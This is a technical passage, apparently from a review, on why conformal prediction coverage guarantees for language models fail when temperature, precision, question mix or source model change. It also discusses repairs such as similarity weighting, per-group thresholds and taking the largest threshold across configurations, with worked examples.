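Coverage can also fall when the questions stay the same but the model's settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four tasks with fixed lists of options. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining three levels of numerical precision (16, 8 or 4 bits per weight) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. Operators lower precision to save memory, and temperature may change when a service changes its defaults.

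The table shows results at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a 90% target. "Matched" thresholds come from that configuration and "mismatched" ones from the other 11. All figures are averages over the eight models, and "worst" uses each model's lowest coverage.

| Task | Coverage: matched | Coverage: mismatched, mean | Coverage: mismatched, worst | Options per set: matched → mismatched, mean |
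|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exams) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 | 7.1 → 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 | 2.0 → 1.4 |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 | 1.6 → 1.3 |
| MobileActions (phone commands) | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 | 1.0 → 1.0 |

With the worst threshold, one model's prediction sets contained the right answer only 44% of the time on MMLU-Pro. This failure is easy to mistake for an improvement because the sets get smaller and look more precise.

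The cause is that temperature changes the scores. Take a question with two options whose logits differ by 3. Dividing the logits by the temperature before the softmax gives these scores for the right option, where the score is one minus its probability:

| | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right option has the higher logit | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| Right option has the lower logit | 0.998 | 0.82 |

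On a hard task, a 90% coverage target requires the set to include many correct options that the model ranked low, such as the one in the second row. A threshold of 0.9 fitted at temperature 2 would keep that option. At temperature 0.5, its score rises to 0.998, above the threshold, so the set excludes it. Small models often get MMLU-Pro questions wrong, which is probably why coverage fell most on that benchmark.

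On an easy task, the opposite failure can occur. If the model is right more than 90% of the time, the threshold falls among scores like those in the first row. A threshold of 0.01 fitted at temperature 0.5 would exclude both options at temperature 2, leaving an empty set. This appears to have happened to Qwen2.5-7B on DBPedia-14. At temperature 0.5, mismatched thresholds gave it an average coverage of 0.946, above the target. But its results across all four temperatures imply that, at the three higher ones, the worst threshold left nearly every set empty and so covered almost no right answers.

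This explanation fits the main pattern, but Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory that predicts the size of the drop for a given model. Labels of several tokens complicate it, because temperature rescales each token's probabilities separately and can change the order of the options. Doula and Mühlhäuser also conclude that temperature and precision can each cause a mismatch by itself. Their averages don't establish this for precision, because the mismatched thresholds also come from different temperatures.

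### False claims that the filter was not fitted on

Claim filtering, which deletes doubtful claims from a longer response, depends on the same assumption. Chen and colleagues tested it on responses that models had written using reference texts. They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with false ones written by GPT-5 nano, using only false claims that the model judged it could have written itself. As more claims were replaced, the share of filtered responses with no false claims dropped sharply and fell below the target. In mathematics, the share fell rapidly even when only 10% of the true claims were replaced.

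A filter that misses few distractors can still fail often, because a response counts as correct only if the filter removes every false claim. Suppose the filter works on 90% of ordinary responses and each distractor independently has a 5% chance of getting through. With 5 distractors in a response, the filter catches them all with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.77, so about 0.9 × 0.77 = 70% of responses are fully correct. With 10 distractors, about 54% of responses are fully correct.

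A very high target raised factuality again, but the filter then deleted far more true claims. Chen and colleagues also tried adding distractors to the labelled responses that set the threshold. When distractors made up 25% of the test claims, the filter missed the target with 10% distractors in the labelled set. It met the target with 25% or 50%, but many more responses came out empty. The scores did not separate plausible false claims from true ones, so a stricter threshold removed both.

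The distractors were in the responses rather than in the retrieved documents, so the test measures what happens once a response contains false text. It doesn't measure how often misleading documents lead to false text in a response.

In another test, the threshold came from GPT-4 responses but was used to filter claims from small open models. Factuality again fell below target, especially at high targets and in mathematics. Part of this drop may come from a change of grader, since people labelled the GPT-4 claims and GPT-5 nano labelled the new ones. GPT-5 nano agreed with each of two human checkers about 77% of the time, and the checkers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The labelled set was also small. With 50 examples and a 90% target, coverage varies by about 4 percentage points between sets by chance.

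### False guarantees and expired ones

These results do not contradict the conformal theorem, because the new cases were not exchangeable with the labelled ones. Without exchangeability, coverage can fall to zero. Doula and Mühlhäuser give an extreme example in which every labelled score is 0 and every new score is 1, so the threshold is 0 and no new case is covered.

A guarantee can be false from the start, or it can be true and later stop applying. A developer who sets a threshold using GPT-4's claims has no basis for promising 90% factuality from a different model. If the developer instead uses the model's own answers at temperature 2, the guarantee is true at that setting. It stops applying if an operator lowers the temperature to 0.5, and it would be false to keep advertising 90% coverage there. The guarantee would apply again if the operator restored the temperature to 2.

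Coverage can also meet a guarantee on average but fall short in a single setting, as it can for a single group of questions. Doula and Mühlhäuser set one threshold on data pooled from all 12 configurations. On MMLU-Pro at 4-bit precision, coverage averaged about 0.90 over the four temperatures but was only 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5, so a user whose service always runs at 0.5 would get the lower coverage.

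Anyone reporting a conformal guarantee should therefore state the conditions it depends on, including the model version, prompt, temperature, numerical precision and source of the questions. Otherwise, nobody can tell when the guarantee no longer applies. Regular checks on newly labelled questions also help. Checking 100 questions is enough to detect a fall in coverage from 0.90 to 0.64, but not from 0.90 to 0.87.

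### Weighting labelled questions by similarity

If the questions change, a developer can give more weight to the labelled ones that resemble the new ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, turn every question into an embedding z and train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. The weight of labelled question i is

wᵢ = [P(new | zᵢ) / P(old | zᵢ)] × (number of old questions / number of new questions)

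This estimates how many times more common such questions are in the new set than in the old one. The method needs a batch of new questions but not their answers. The threshold q is the smallest score that satisfies

Σ wᵢ over cases with a score of at most q ≥ (1 − α) × (Σ wᵢ + λ)

where λ is the largest weight. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

Suppose the labelled set has 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, with the probabilities in the first table, and the new questions are half easy and half hard. Each easy question gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each hard one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The labelled questions have a total weight of 1,000, and a new hard question adds 5, so the questions whose correct answer is kept must have a total weight of at least 0.9 × 1,005 = 904.5. Keeping options with a probability of at least 0.3 gives 0.9 × 500 + 0.6 × 500 = 750, which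 is too little. Lowering the cutoff to 0.1 gives 0.97 × 500 + 0.85 × 500 = 910, which is enough. Coverage is then 91% overall but only 85% on hard questions. Without weights, coverage on the new questions would be about 81%, if probabilities are evenly spread within each row of the table.

Unequal weights also reduce the information in the labelled set. Its effective size is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

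which is 360 here instead of 1,000. If all the new questions were hard and the labelled set had only five hard ones, λ would make up a sixth of the total. No finite threshold could then reach 90%, and the method would return every option.

Exact weights restore the guarantee in the original form of weighted conformal prediction, which uses the new question's own weight in place of λ. This requires the relationship between questions and answers to stay the same, so that only the mix of questions changes. Lin and colleagues need a looser condition, that questions with similar embeddings have similar score distributions. With some independence assumptions, they prove that

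coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 × Σ E[πᵢ × TVᵢ], where πᵢ = wᵢ / (Σ wⱼ + λ)

TVᵢ is the total variation distance between the score distributions for labelled question i and the new question, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If the weighted average of TVᵢ is 0.05, the guarantee falls from 90% to 80%. A developer can't calculate this loss without labels for the new questions. The condition may well fail if embeddings reflect a question's topic better than its difficulty.

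Lin and colleagues tested the method on 16 open models. For each of the 272 ordered pairs of 17 exam subjects, they set the threshold on one subject and tested it on the other. With a 90% target, median coverage without weighting was below 90% for several models. Weighting raised the median for every model and left fewer pairs far below the target. It also made the sets larger, though Lin and colleagues call the increase modest.

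Coverage improved most where ordinary conformal prediction had the worst coverage. Enlarging every set would produce much the same pattern, because a pair that already has 98% coverage can hardly improve, so the pattern is weak evidence for Lin and colleagues' claim that the method does more than that. Part of the gain may come from λ, which raises the threshold whether or not the weights are informative. A fairer test would compare the method with ordinary conformal prediction at a coverage target strict enough to give sets of the same average size.

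Separate thresholds for easy and hard questions avoid the need to estimate weights. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this group-by-group approach to claim filtering. If every group has at least 90% coverage, any mixture of the groups does too, so the guarantee holds even when the proportions of easy and hard questions change. The guarantee still fails if questions within a group get harder.

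An operator may also want a system to answer a minimum share of questions while keeping errors among its answers below a limit. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the weights are unknown, no procedure can certify both guarantees for every possible shift, however much data it has. This holds even if there is a known limit on how much more common any kind of question can become. In 1,024 simulated cases, a method that knew the true weights could certify 583. A practical version that estimated the weights within fixed groups could certify only 8, and it certified nothing on a real shift from Wikipedia questions to news questions. Neither method violated its guarantees in the simulations. Weighted conformal prediction did in 40 cases, although it was never designed to guarantee both.

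### Taking the largest threshold

Weighting by question does nothing about a change of temperature. The questions are the same, so all the true weights are 1 and the threshold stays where it was. If the developer knows which settings the system might use, a simple repair is to compute a threshold q_c for each configuration c and use the largest:

q_max = max over c of q_c

Raising a threshold can only add options, so the set contains everything that the right threshold for the current configuration would have kept, and coverage is at least 90% in each configuration. Instead of exchangeability across settings, this guarantee assumes that the current configuration is on the list and that labelled and new cases are exchangeable within it.

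On MMLU-Pro at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, using the largest threshold raised average coverage from 0.64 with mismatched thresholds to 0.92. Its sets averaged 7.5 options, only slightly more than the 7.1 with matched thresholds, presumably because low temperatures already need the highest thresholds on this task. The increase in set size is larger at other temperatures. The next table averages over all four temperatures at the same precision.

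| Task | Coverage with the largest threshold | Options per set: matched → largest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.98 | 7.1 → 8.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.97 | 2.0 → 3.8 |
| DBPedia-14 | 0.95 | 1.6 → 4.4 |
| MobileActions | 0.93 | 1.0 → 1.6 |

MMLU-Pro questions have at most ten options, so a set of 8.9 options rules out almost none of them. Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried inferring the current configuration from the model's probabilities and using the largest threshold among the plausible configurations. This gave even larger sets at a temperature of 0.5, averaging 8.6 options on MMLU-Pro, because the method has to divide its allowed error between identifying the configuration and covering the answer.

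When the developer knows the new setting, fitting a new threshold is better than using the largest threshold from the tested configurations. The right answers to multiple-choice questions don't depend on temperature or precision, so the developer can rerun the model on the questions already labelled. The largest threshold is more useful when a provider may change the settings without notice, but the developer then has to guess which settings to test. A temperature of 0.2, for example, could require a higher threshold than any of the 12 configurations tested.
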